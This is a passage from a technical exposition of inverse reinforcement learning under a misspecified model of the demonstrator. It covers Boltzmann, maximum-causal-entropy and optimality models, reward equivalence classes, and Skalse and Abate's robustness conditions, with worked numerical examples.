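# Which errors in the model of the demonstrator inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

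## Inferring a reward from behaviour with a wrong model of the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. It searches for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every event, that would explain the agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Engineers use IRL when a task is easier to demonstrate than to write down as a reward function, and biologists have used it to study the strategies of animals. The economists' theory of revealed preference is related and older, but Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement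 learning* that work on eliciting preferences mostly treats single decisions, whereas IRL treats sequences of decisions in which one choice affects later ones.

Behaviour alone does not determine a reward. Someone who takes the slow train may like slow trains or may have misread the timetable. To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner (the algorithm doing the inference) needs a behavioural model, which maps a reward function to the policy, or pattern of behaviour, expected from a demonstrator with that reward.

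The demonstrator models in common use are short formulas, and people are more complicated than that. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) remarks that a complete account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Any model applied to real people is therefore wrong somewhere, or misspecified. The practical question is whether a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gave the first exact answers for the models behind most IRL algorithms.

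### A two-branch example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. A transition function τ gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a distribution μ0 gives the probability of each starting state. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to the move from state s to state s' by action a. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps away by 0.81.

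A very small MDP illustrates the definitions. The agent starts in s0, where the action "left" leads to s_L and "right" leads to s_R, both with reward 0. In s_L, action a gives reward 1 and action b gives 0. In s_R, both actions give 0.9. Every action in s_L and s_R leads to a final state where the reward is always 0, and γ = 0.9. Going left leads to the larger reward if the agent then picks a, while going right leads to a reward of 0.9 whichever action the agent picks next.

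A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of one run through the MDP is the sum of its discounted rewards, Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and J(π) is the expected return of the policy. In the example, J(π) depends only on p, the probability of going left, and q, the probability of choosing a in s_L.

J(π) = 0.9·p·q + 0.81·(1 − p)

Going left and then choosing a is worth 0.9, going right is worth 0.81, and going left and then choosing b is worth 0. The policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by J, so it contains more than the identity of the best policy. For example, it places "always right" (0.81) above "go left, then toss a coin" (0.45).

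Other quantities describe the prospects from a given point onwards. The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s for an agent that follows π. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the same thing for an agent that first takes action a and follows π after that. The advantage is the difference between them, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). A star marks the versions for an agent that acts optimally from then on, and the optimal Q-value satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

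Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γ maxₐ' Q*(S', a')]

E is the average over the possible next states S'. In the example, Q*(s0, left) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and Q*(s0, right) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so V*(s0) = 0.9 and the optimal advantage of going right is −0.09. In s_L the optimal advantage of b is −1. Optimal advantages are never positive, and an optimal policy takes only actions whose optimal advantage is zero.

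The last piece of vocabulary is the occupancy measure η^π. It is a list with one entry for each possible move (s, a, s'), and the entry is Σₜ γᵗ P(the agent makes that move at step t), a discounted count of how often the policy makes the move. For "left, then a" the entry for the first move is 1, the entry for the second is 0.9, and the endless stay in the final state contributes 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. Written as a list in the same order, the reward function turns the expected return into a dot product:

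J(π) = η^π · R

For "left, then a" this gives 1×0 + 0.9×1 + 8.1×0 = 0.9, as before. The occupancy measure depends only on the policy and the environment, and the formula is linear in the reward. Changing the reward therefore changes only the weights used to rank the occupancy measures, which makes it much easier to work out when two rewards rank all policies alike.

### Three models of the demonstrator

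Most IRL algorithms rest on one of three behavioural models. The oldest is optimality, in which the demonstrator takes only actions that maximise Q*. Ng and Russell's algorithms use it. In the example, an optimal demonstrator always goes left and chooses a, so a single observed step to the right contradicts the model.

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes. The demonstrator chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its optimal Q-value:

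π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σₐ' exp(β Q*(s, a'))

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula to infer rewards from demonstrations. It gives the probability of the observed actions under each candidate reward, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of that reward given the actions. They interpreted the positive number β as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well, so a larger β means less noise. Skalse and Abate call β the temperature parameter, which can confuse readers who know the formula from physics, where temperature is 1/β and a higher temperature means more noise.

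At β = 1 the demonstrator in the example goes left with probability exp(0.9) / (exp(0.9) + exp(0.81)) ≈ 2.460 / 4.708 ≈ 0.522. In s_L it chooses a with probability 0.731, and in s_R it chooses each action with probability one half. The gap of 0.09 between the branches has little effect on the first choice at β = 1, but at β = 10 the demonstrator would go left with probability 0.711.

Q*(s0, left) = 0.9 is the value of going left if the demonstrator then acts optimally in s_L, but this demonstrator chooses b there more than a quarter of the time. On average, it gets a reward of 0.73 on arrival in the left branch, compared with a certain 0.9 in the right branch. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator still chooses left more often than right, because its choice probabilities depend on the optimal Q-values, which don't account for its own later mistakes.

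The third model, maximum causal entropy (MCE), does take account of them, in a way. Here the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

J_MCE(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)))]

H is the Shannon entropy of the choice in the current state, which is 0 for a certain choice and log 2 ≈ 0.693 for a fair coin toss. The positive weight α sets how much the bonus counts. Skalse and Abate motivate the model with two train routes, one direct and the other slightly faster but dependent on catching several connections. A traveller with limited planning ability may well prefer the direct train because that plan still works if they make mistakes. Similarly, an agent that values randomness will favour situations in which a random choice does little damage.

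The policy that maximises this objective has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with 1/α in the place of β and a different quantity in the place of Q*. This is the soft Q-function, which satisfies its own recursion:

Q_soft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γ α log Σₐ' exp(Q_soft(S', a') / α)]

π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) / α) / Σₐ' exp(Q_soft(s, a') / α)

The logarithm of the sum replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. It is always larger than the maximum, and the gap is widest when several actions are about equally good. With α = 1, the soft value of s_L is log(exp(1) + exp(0)) ≈ 1.313 and that of s_R is log(2·exp(0.9)) ≈ 1.593. The final state adds the same bonus to both branches, so it doesn't affect the comparison. After discounting, the right branch has a value about 0.252 higher, so the demonstrator goes left with probability about 0.437. The same reward function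 made the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator favour left.

### Copying a demonstrator and learning what the demonstrator wants

How much a wrong reward matters depends on what the learner uses it for. One use is imitation. The simplest way to imitate is behaviour cloning, which copies the observed actions state by state but gives no guidance in states the demonstrator never visited. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a robot that fails at intersections the expert never drove through. A reward function still applies at a new intersection, so IRL can improve on behaviour cloning. But the reward is then only a means to imitating the expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never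 recover that reward.

The other use is to find out what somebody wants. Ramachandran and Amir mention a poker program that could learn an opponent's reward function, including a fondness for certain hands, and exploit it. A machine that acts on a person's behalf also needs to know that person's reward, so that it can help them. For these purposes, a reward that leads to the right behaviour is not enough.

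In the example, suppose a learner watches an optimal demonstrator go left and choose a, and infers a reward of 1 for going left, 1 for choosing a, and 0 for anything else. The best policy under this reward is the demonstrator's, so the reward is perfect for imitation. But if a becomes unavailable, someone who trusts the learned reward still goes left, because that step is rewarded, and collects nothing that the demonstrator values. The demonstrator would have gone right and collected 0.9. The theorems of Skalse and Abate are about this second use, as is Skalse (2025), an Oxford thesis that shares the title *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

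### When the assumed model differs from the true one

The formal set-up has four ingredients. The demonstrator has a true reward function R*. A true behavioural model g turns it into the policy g(R*), and this policy is the learner's data. The learner, however, assumes a behavioural model f. It looks for a reward function that would have produced the same policy if f were correct, and it settles on some R_H with

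f(R_H) = g(R*)

The learner's model is correct if f and g are the same function, and misspecified otherwise. The equation describes what a learner infers from unlimited data, when it knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, so it leaves out sampling error. It applies to any algorithm that finds a reward fitting the policy under f. A behavioural model in this sense includes the transition function τ and the discount factor γ as well as a theory of human choice, because computing Q* requires them. A learner with the right formula but the wrong γ therefore has the wrong f.

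Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both the reward and the model of the demonstrator. Any reward function fits any policy under some model, such as one that returns the observed policy whatever the reward. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because a demonstrator who pursues R* and one whose reward is −R* but who acts as if it were R* behave identically and take about equally long to describe. The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which cannot be learned from observation.

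The learner therefore has to assume a model f of the demonstrator, and a wrong f can lead it to a harmful reward. Let R* be the reward in the example, let the demonstrator be entropy-maximising with α = 1, and let the learner assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. The demonstrator goes left with probability 0.437. Under the assumed model, more frequent actions have higher optimal Q-values, so the learner concludes that right is better than left by 0.252. One reward that fits is R* with an extra 0.342 for going right from s0. A planner that optimises this R_H goes right and gets 0.81 under R*, where 0.9 was available.

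R_H also reproduces the observed probabilities exactly in every state, so the learner cannot tell from the data that the model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes more generally that the reward implied by a wrong behavioural model is still well defined but need not be the agent's own. It distinguishes this problem from statistical misspecification, in which the learner's family of policies or Q-functions is too narrow to contain the right one. A richer family fixes only the statistical problem.

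Even with a correct model of the demonstrator, several rewards usually produce the same policy, so we can't expect R_H to equal R*. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Ng and Russell recognised this at the outset and used heuristics to choose, from the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy beats the others by as much as possible. This gives a definite answer but doesn't guarantee that it is the demonstrator's reward.

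The question is therefore when R_H is good enough, whatever R* is. Skalse and Abate use a weaker standard, which requires R_H and R* to have the same optimal policies, and a stronger one, which requires them to order policies the same way. The extra reward for going right fails both. Rewarding both going left and choosing a meets the weaker standard but fails the stronger, since it ranks "left, then b" above "always right". The weaker standard would be enough if the learner could always compute an optimal policy and the environment never changed. In most complex environments nobody can compute an optimal policy, so the learner has to choose among imperfect ones and needs a reward that ranks those correctly too.

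## When two reward functions order all policies the same way

Skalse and Abate call two reward functions order-equivalent (ORD) in an environment if they order all policies the same way, and optimum-equivalent (OPT) if they have the same optimal policies. Order-equivalence implies optimum-equivalence, and a small change to the two-branch example shows how differently two optimum-equivalent rewards can order the remaining policies.

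If the reward in s_R drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the expected return becomes J(π) = 0.9·p·q + 0.45·(1 − p). Going left and choosing a is still the best plan, so the new reward is optimum-equivalent to the old one. An agent that goes left but chooses a only 70% of the time earns 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 under either reward. An agent that always goes right earns 0.81 under the old reward and 0.45 under the new one. Anyone who used the new reward to choose between these two policies would pick the wrong one.

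Skalse and Abate require an optimal policy to take optimal actions even in states it never reaches. An agent that always goes left gets the same return whatever it would have done in s_R. But if one action in s_R gave less reward than the other, a policy that would choose that action there would not count as optimal.

### Four ways to change a reward

Potential shaping adds a term that depends on where the agent is and where it goes next. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state,

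R₂(s, a, s') = R₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies under any transition function and any starting distribution. In the example, set Φ(s_L) = 1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. This adds 0.9 to the reward for the step into s_L and subtracts 1 from the reward for both steps out of it, so the agent now gets 0.9 for going left, 0 for a and −1 for b. Going left and choosing a still returns 0.9, and going left and choosing b still returns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The rewards for individual steps have changed, but every policy has the same return as before.

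Over a run that starts in s₀, the added terms after discounting are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), so the return of every run from s₀ falls by the same amount. The Q-value and soft Q-value of each action in state s also fall by Φ(s), so the gaps between actions don't change. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. For example, with γ = 0.9, setting Φ = −10 in every state adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward at each step.

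Next-state redistribution (S'-redistribution) moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average:

E[R₂(s, a, S')] = E[R₁(s, a, S')] for every s and a

Suppose going left led to s_L 80% of the time and to s_R otherwise, with a reward of 0 in both cases. Changing the rewards to 1 for arriving in s_L and −4 for arriving in s_R would keep the average at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so every policy's expected return would stay the same. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward of an impossible move. In the original example, "left" never leads to s_R, so that move could have a reward of 1,000 without any effect. Redistribution depends on the transition probabilities and shaping depends on γ, so two reward functions that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another.

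Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a constant above zero. Tripling the example's reward turns 0.9 and 0.81 into 2.7 and 2.43, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

Optimality-preserving transformations are much more permissive. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is a function ψ of the state with

E[R₂(s, a, S') + γψ(S')] ≤ ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁

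We can therefore choose any value ψ(s) for each state, set the rewards of the optimal actions so that they achieve that value, and set the rewards of all other actions so that they achieve less. In the example, let ψ(s0) = 5, ψ(s_L) = 2 and ψ = 0 for s_R and the final state. The reward for a must then be 2, and the reward for b can be anything less, such as 1.9. The reward for going left must be 3.2, because 3.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 5, while going right can have any reward below 5, such as −7. Both actions in s_R were optimal, so both must have reward 0, and the same is true of the final state.

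Under this new reward, "left, then a" is worth 5 and is still the best plan. But "left, then b", which used to earn nothing, is now worth 4.91, and "always right", which used to be almost as good as the best policy, is now worth −7.

### Why nothing else preserves the ordering

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that two rewards are order-equivalent exactly when some combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. These changes preserve the ordering because redistribution leaves J unchanged, shaping shifts it by a constant and scaling multiplies it by a positive number. Proving that no other change preserves the ordering is harder.

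The proof relies on the occupancy measures of the previous section. Since J(π) = η^π · R, the difference between two policies is

J(π₁) − J(π₂) = (η^π₁ − η^π₂) · R

and the ranking depends only on the sign of this number. Call D the space spanned by all differences between occupancy measures. Any reward splits into a part that lies in D and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributes the same amount to every policy's return, so it cannot affect the ranking. The part in D can be longer or shorter without changing any sign. All that matters is its direction.

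Two rewards that point in different directions within D must also disagree about some pair of policies. Skalse and Abate show that occupancy measures fill a solid region, not a thin curve that might miss the places where the two rewards disagree. A policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. If a policy takes every action with positive probability, dividing the count for each action in its occupancy measure by the count for its state recovers the policy. The map from these policies to occupancy measures is therefore one-to-one. It is also continuous, so by invariance of domain, a theorem from topology, their occupancy measures fill a solid region with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. From any point inside this region one can move a little in every direction, so when the two rewards point in different directions, some small move raises the return under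 one and lowers it under the other.

Counting dimensions shows that shaping and redistribution account for the whole perpendicular part. A reward function in the example has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. D has 4 dimensions, so the reward can vary in the other 28 without affecting the ranking. Redistribution supplies 24 of these. Each of the 8 state-action pairs has 4 next-state rewards whose average must be preserved, which leaves 3 free. Shaping supplies the other 4, one for each state's potential. Only the zero change belongs to both kinds, so together they cover all 28. The same count works for any number of states and actions, provided the agent can reach every state.

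The four dimensions of D are easy to write out in the example. Let c and d be the two actions in s_R and e and f the two in the final state. Let u be the probability of c and v the probability of e. Write R(left), R(a) and so on for the reward of each action. Then

J(π) = constant + x·p + y·p·q + z·(1 − p)·u + w·v

x = R(left) + 0.9·R(b) − R(right) − 0.9·R(d)

y = 0.9·(R(a) − R(b))

z = 0.9·(R(c) − R(d))

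w = 8.1·(R(e) − R(f))

The original reward has x = −0.81, y = 0.9 and z = w = 0. Another reward is order-equivalent to it exactly when its four numbers are a positive multiple of these. It is optimum-equivalent if y > 0, x + y > 0 and z = w = 0. In the x–y plane, the order-equivalent rewards lie on a ray from the origin, and the optimum-equivalent rewards fill a wedge around that ray.

Two of the earlier rewards lie inside the wedge but off the ray. Lowering the reward in s_R to 0.5 gives x = −0.45 and y = 0.9, and the reward of 1 for going left and 1 for choosing a has x = 1. The reward that the learner inferred when it mistook an entropy-maximising demonstrator for a Boltzmann-rational one has x = −1.152 and y = 0.9. It falls outside the wedge because x + y is negative.

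The three changes to a reward that preserve its ordering of policies don't depend on the distribution of starting states. So if two rewards order policies the same way for one starting distribution, they also do so for every other starting distribution from which the agent can reach all states.

Similarly, in the theory of choice under risk, two utility functions over a finite set of outcomes give the same preferences between all lotteries exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. In an MDP, the outcomes are whole runs and the return is the utility of a run. Skalse and Abate show that multiplying the return by a positive number and adding a constant corresponds exactly to scaling and shaping the reward. Redistribution also preserves the order of policies, because the policies available in one environment cannot produce every lottery over runs, so some differences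 between rewards do not affect the order.

The matching theorem for the weaker standard is that two rewards are optimum-equivalent exactly when they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation. The 2023 paper credits it to earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. If the rewards differ by such a transformation, the condition on ψ is the Bellman equation for the optimal value function of R₂. This equation has only one solution, so ψ must be that value function. The actions that reach equality are then the optimal actions under R₂, and by definition they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if two rewards share their optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ serves as ψ.

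### What a correct model leaves undetermined

Even a learner with the right model of the demonstrator and unlimited data cannot distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy. Skalse and Abate call the resulting grouping of rewards the ambiguity of the model, and they derive it for each of the three standard models.

For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the ratio of two action probabilities in a state depends only on the gap between their optimal Q-values. A learner that knows β can therefore compute all the gaps, and with them the optimal advantage A*(s, a) of every action. What it cannot compute is the overall level V*(s) of each state. By the Bellman equation, a reward has these advantages if and only if

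E[R(s, a, S')] = A*(s, a) + V*(s) − γE[V*(S')]

and every choice of V* gives a valid solution. The freedom to choose V* is potential shaping with Φ = −V*. The equation also constrains only the average reward over next states, which leaves redistribution free. So a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, and nothing else remains open.

In the example, setting V* to zero gives the reward 0 for going left, −0.09 for going right, 0 for a, −1 for b and 0 for everything else. This reward doesn't look much like the original, but it has x = −0.81 and y = 0.9.

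The calculation for an entropy-maximising (MCE) demonstrator is almost the same. Here α·log π(a | s) equals the soft Q-value of the action minus the soft value V_soft(s) of the state, and substituting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

E[R(s, a, S')] = α·log π(a | s) + V_soft(s) − γE[V_soft(S')]

The learner is again free to choose the value function and how to spread reward over next states, so the reward is determined only up to shaping and redistribution. Both changes preserve the policy ordering, so a learner with a correct Boltzmann or MCE model always ends up with a reward that ranks policies correctly, at least in the environment where it learned. The ambiguity that worried the inventors of IRL is therefore harmless for these two models. For instance, the all-zero reward fits only a demonstrator who chooses uniformly at random in every state.

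Positive scaling also preserves the ordering of policies, but it is not part of this ambiguity. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes fewer mistakes when its reward is doubled. The learner can use this to tell the two rewards apart only because it takes β or α as given, since doubling the reward while halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged.

An optimal demonstrator reveals much less about the reward. Several actions may tie for best in a state, so in their main version Skalse and Abate assume that the learner observes the set of all optimal actions in every state. Two rewards then produce the same observations exactly when they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation. The learner is certain to find a reward with the right optimal policies, but it cannot infer how the true reward orders all policies. If it observes that the demonstrator goes left and chooses a, and that both actions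 are optimal in s_R and in the final state, it can infer only that the reward lies somewhere in the wedge. The wedge includes rewards under which "always right" is nearly the best policy and rewards under which it is very bad.

The optimality model always determines the ordering only in environments with a single state and two actions. A policy there is just the probability of taking the first action, so knowing which action is better is enough to order all policies. With three actions, if only the first is optimal, the rewards (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) both fit, but they rank the other two actions differently. The ordering can still be determined in some cases in larger environments. For example, if two of the three actions are optimal, a policy's return depends only on how often it takes the third, which fixes the ordering. Skalse and Abate regard such cases as marginal.

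The result also depends on the learner seeing every optimal action. Suppose the demonstrator always takes c in s_R out of habit, though d is just as good. The learner would see the same behaviour if the reward for d were only 0.5, which would make d suboptimal. Skalse and Abate prove that any version of the optimality model that sometimes omits an optimal action fails to determine even the optimal policies. The model that guarantees the right optimal policies therefore assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time, which is a strong assumption because people have habits.

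Any quantity computed from a reward, such as a policy or a Q-function, groups together the rewards that give the same answer, and some groupings are finer than others. For two such quantities f and g, if every group of f lies inside a single group of g, then knowing f is enough to work out g, and data from f are at least as informative about the reward as data from g. Skalse and Abate draw this as an arrow from f to g, and the arrows form a lattice. The table runs from the finest grouping to the coarsest.

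| What the learner knows | What remains open in the reward | Determines the policy ordering? | Determines the optimal policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Q-function | Redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann or MCE policy | Redistribution, shaping | Yes | Yes |
| Policy ordering | Redistribution, shaping, positive scaling | Yes | Yes |
| All optimal actions in every state | Optimality-preserving transformations | Only with one state and two actions | Yes |
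| Some of the optimal actions in every state | More than optimality-preserving transformations | No | No |

The order is useful because a policy computed from a Q-function cannot recover information that the Q-function lacks. If the Q-function is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is every policy computed from it, so we don't need a separate proof for each one. The rows here form a single line, but this is not true in general. For example, the optimal value function V* and the Boltzmann policy cannot be ranked against each other, because raising the reward for b from 0 to 0.5 changes the Boltzmann policy but not V*, while shaping changes V* but not the Boltzmann policy.

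### Earlier results, and the economists' version

Ng and Russell characterised the ambiguity for optimal demonstrators in 2000, for rewards that depend only on the current state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch did the same in 2021 for entropy-maximising demonstrators and rewards that depend on the state and the action. They also showed that observing the same demonstrator in several environments reduces the ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2023), Skalse and colleagues added Boltzmann-rational demonstrators and also let the reward depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate built their account of ambiguity on that paper.

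If the reward depends on the next state, averaging it over next states gives a reward on states and actions with the same J, but only for the transition probabilities used in the average. Redistribution does not appear separately in the older results because they use rewards that depend only on s and a. For such rewards, one formula, R(s, a) + γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s), describes the whole ambiguity of the MCE model and combines shaping with the averaging.

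Economists reached much of this independently. In dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics, the analyst assumes that people choose optimally but act on private reasons that the data do not record. The usual model represents these reasons as random bonuses, one for each action in each period, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with unit scale and mean zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that this model is equivalent to the MCE model with α = 1. Both give the same Q-function and the same probability for every sequence of states and actions, so an analyst cannot distinguish them from such data, however much is available.

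The ambiguity theorem for MCE policies therefore applies word for word to the economists' model. The inferred reward would be the same under both models, but its meaning differs. An economist who watches someone take the slower train assumes they had a good reason that day, whereas the MCE account attributes the choice to a general preference for randomness.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that one of the basic problems the two fields share is that several rewards can explain the same behaviour. They add that machine learning researchers mostly want to train an agent, while economists want to predict how people would respond to a change, as in a study of Danish car owners that simulated a lower tax on new cars.

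Economists often deal with the ambiguity by adding a normalisation, such as setting the reward of one reference action in each state to zero, which leaves a single reward function. In the two-branch example, if the reference actions are "right", b, d and f, the rewards are −0.81 for going left, 1 for choosing a, and 0 for everything else. If "left" is the reference in s0 instead, the reward is 0.81 for going right and 0 for going left. Both versions have the correct x and y, so both rank all policies correctly. Read literally, though, the first means that the demonstrator dislikes going left and the second that they like going right, when in fact they are indifferent to both steps and care only about what comes after. A normalisation is safe for ranking policies in the environment that produced the data, but it can mislead anyone who treats the individual numbers as preferences.

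Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that some questions can be answered without normalisation. They fix α at 1, because behaviour cannot distinguish it from the scale of the reward, and use the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities in place of the reward, which is what the formula above gives when V_soft is zero. For the MCE demonstrator in the example, this reward is −0.827 for going left, −0.575 for going right, −0.313 for a, −1.313 for b, and −0.693 for each action in s_R and in the final state. None of these values resembles the true reward, but under them "left, then a" still beats "always right" by 0.09, exactly the true difference between 0.9 and 0.81.

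## The definition of tolerance and the test that follows from it

A learner with a wrong model of the demonstrator may infer a reward that would in fact have led the demonstrator to a different policy from the one observed. The definition of tolerance uses a grouping P of all reward functions into classes, and such a mistake is harmless if the learned reward is in the same class as the true reward.

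Order-equivalence and optimum-equivalence are only two such groupings. If someone needs the reward only to compute one particular thing, Skalse and Abate suggest putting two rewards in the same class whenever that computation gives the same result for both.

### Four conditions

Let f be the learner's model and g the true one. In the terms of Skalse and Abate, f is P-robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

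1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are in the same class of P (the matching condition).
2. Every policy that g can produce is also a policy that f can produce (the range condition).
3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are in the same class of P (the ambiguity condition).
4. f and g are different functions.

A model is order-robust to an error if it meets these conditions with order-equivalence as P, and optimum-robust if it meets them with optimum-equivalence as P. Order-equivalence is the stronger standard, so a model that is order-robust to an error is also optimum-robust to it. The definition also applies when f and g return something other than a policy, such as a Q-function.

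The learner settles on a reward R_H with f(R_H) = g(R*), and the matching condition guarantees that R_H is in the right class whatever R* is. A single counterexample shows that the condition fails. In the two-branch example, the learner treated an entropy-maximising demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational and inferred the wrong optimal policy, so the Boltzmann model with β = 1 is not optimum-robust to the MCE model with α = 1.

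The other three conditions are not enough by themselves. Suppose f is the Boltzmann model and the demonstrator acts like a Boltzmann-rational agent with the sign of every reward flipped, so that g(R) = f(−R). All three conditions hold, because f and g are different, every policy of this demonstrator is possible under f, and the Boltzmann model meets the ambiguity condition for both standard groupings. But the learner would infer the opposite of what the demonstrator wants.

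The range condition excludes demonstrators who can produce policies that are impossible under the learner's model. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action with positive probability, so no reward produces a policy that never takes some action. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat the missing actions as rare, and they think the condition could be dropped for those algorithms. But without a replacement, the Boltzmann model would then count as robust to a demonstrator who always takes the worst action. No reward produces this policy under the Boltzmann model, so f(R₁) = g(R₂) never happens and the matching condition holds trivially. Yet an algorithm that treated the missing actions as rare would get the reward backwards.

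The ambiguity condition may look unnecessary, since it is about data from f and the data actually come from g. Skalse and Abate justify it with an example of four rewards in two classes:

| Reward | Class | Policy under f | Policy under g |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | A | π₁ | π₁ |
| R₂ | A | π₂ | π₁ |
| R₃ | B | π₂ | π₃ |
| R₄ | B | π₃ | π₃ |

Under f, R₂ and R₃ both produce π₂ even though they belong to different classes, so a learner that assumes f could infer a reward in the wrong class even if f were correct. But g never produces π₂. A learner that sees π₁ infers R₁, one that sees π₃ infers R₄, and both answers are in the right class. The learner succeeds only because the one policy that is ambiguous under f never appears. Skalse and Abate regard this kind of success as spurious, and the ambiguity condition excludes it. The 2023 paper calls a model that meets this condition P-admissible.

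The requirement that f and g differ serves only to exclude the trivial case in which the model has no error. If f and g were the same, the matching condition would be identical to the ambiguity condition and the range condition would hold automatically, so every P-admissible model would be robust to itself.

### What the definition assumes about the learner

The matching condition assumes unlimited data, so collecting more data cannot fix a model that fails it. Even a model that passes may give poor results on a small sample.

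An algorithm also needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, such as taking the simplest one. Skalse and Abate prove that no such rule can make up for an ambiguous model if the true reward could be any reward function. Suppose f(R₁) = f(R₂). The algorithm receives the same policy in both cases, so it returns the same reward. If its rule always leads to the right class, this reward must be in the classes of both R₁ and R₂, so the two classes are the same. A rule that always works therefore exists only if the model meets the ambiguity condition. In that case, all the rewards that fit a given policy are in one class, so any rule for choosing among them works.

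### The composition test

To check the definition directly, we would have to compare f(R₁) with g(R₂) for every pair of reward functions. Skalse and Abate prove a lemma that makes this unnecessary. Let t be a reward transformation, a function that turns each reward function into another one, and suppose t never moves a reward out of its P-class. If f meets the ambiguity condition, then

f is P-robust to misspecification with g exactly when g = f∘t for some such t, and g ≠ f

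where f∘t means "apply t to the reward, then apply f". So the model f tolerates a demonstrator who behaves just as f predicts, but for a slightly different reward, provided that the difference doesn't matter for P.

Suppose first that f is P-robust to misspecification with g, and take any reward R. By the range condition, some reward R' satisfies f(R') = g(R). Let t(R) be any such R'. By the matching condition, t(R) is in the same class as R, and g = f∘t by construction.

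Now suppose that g differs from f and that g = f∘t, where t maps each reward function to one in the same class. The range condition holds because g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R, so f also produces every policy that g produces. For the matching condition, suppose f(R₁) = g(R₂). Then f(R₁) = f(t(R₂)), so R₁ is in the same class as t(R₂) by the ambiguity condition. Since t(R₂) is in the same class as R₂, R₁ is too.

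For order-equivalence, the changes that stay within the classes are shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. For optimum-equivalence, they are the optimality-preserving transformations. Applying f after each of these changes gives the complete list of errors that f tolerates. A change may treat each reward function differently, for example by doubling one and halving another, and need not follow any pattern.

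### One state and three actions

The smallest interesting case has one state and three actions. Every action leads back to the same state, and the rewards can be written as a triple such as (1, 0.5, 0). The future is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the gaps between Q-values, and between soft Q-values, equal the gaps between rewards. The Boltzmann model with parameter β and the MCE model with α = 1/β are therefore identical here, and both choose an action with reward r with probability proportional to exp(βr).

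Let f be this model with β = 1. For the triple (1, 0.5, 0), it predicts probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The learner infers a reward from a policy by taking the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the triple up to an added constant.

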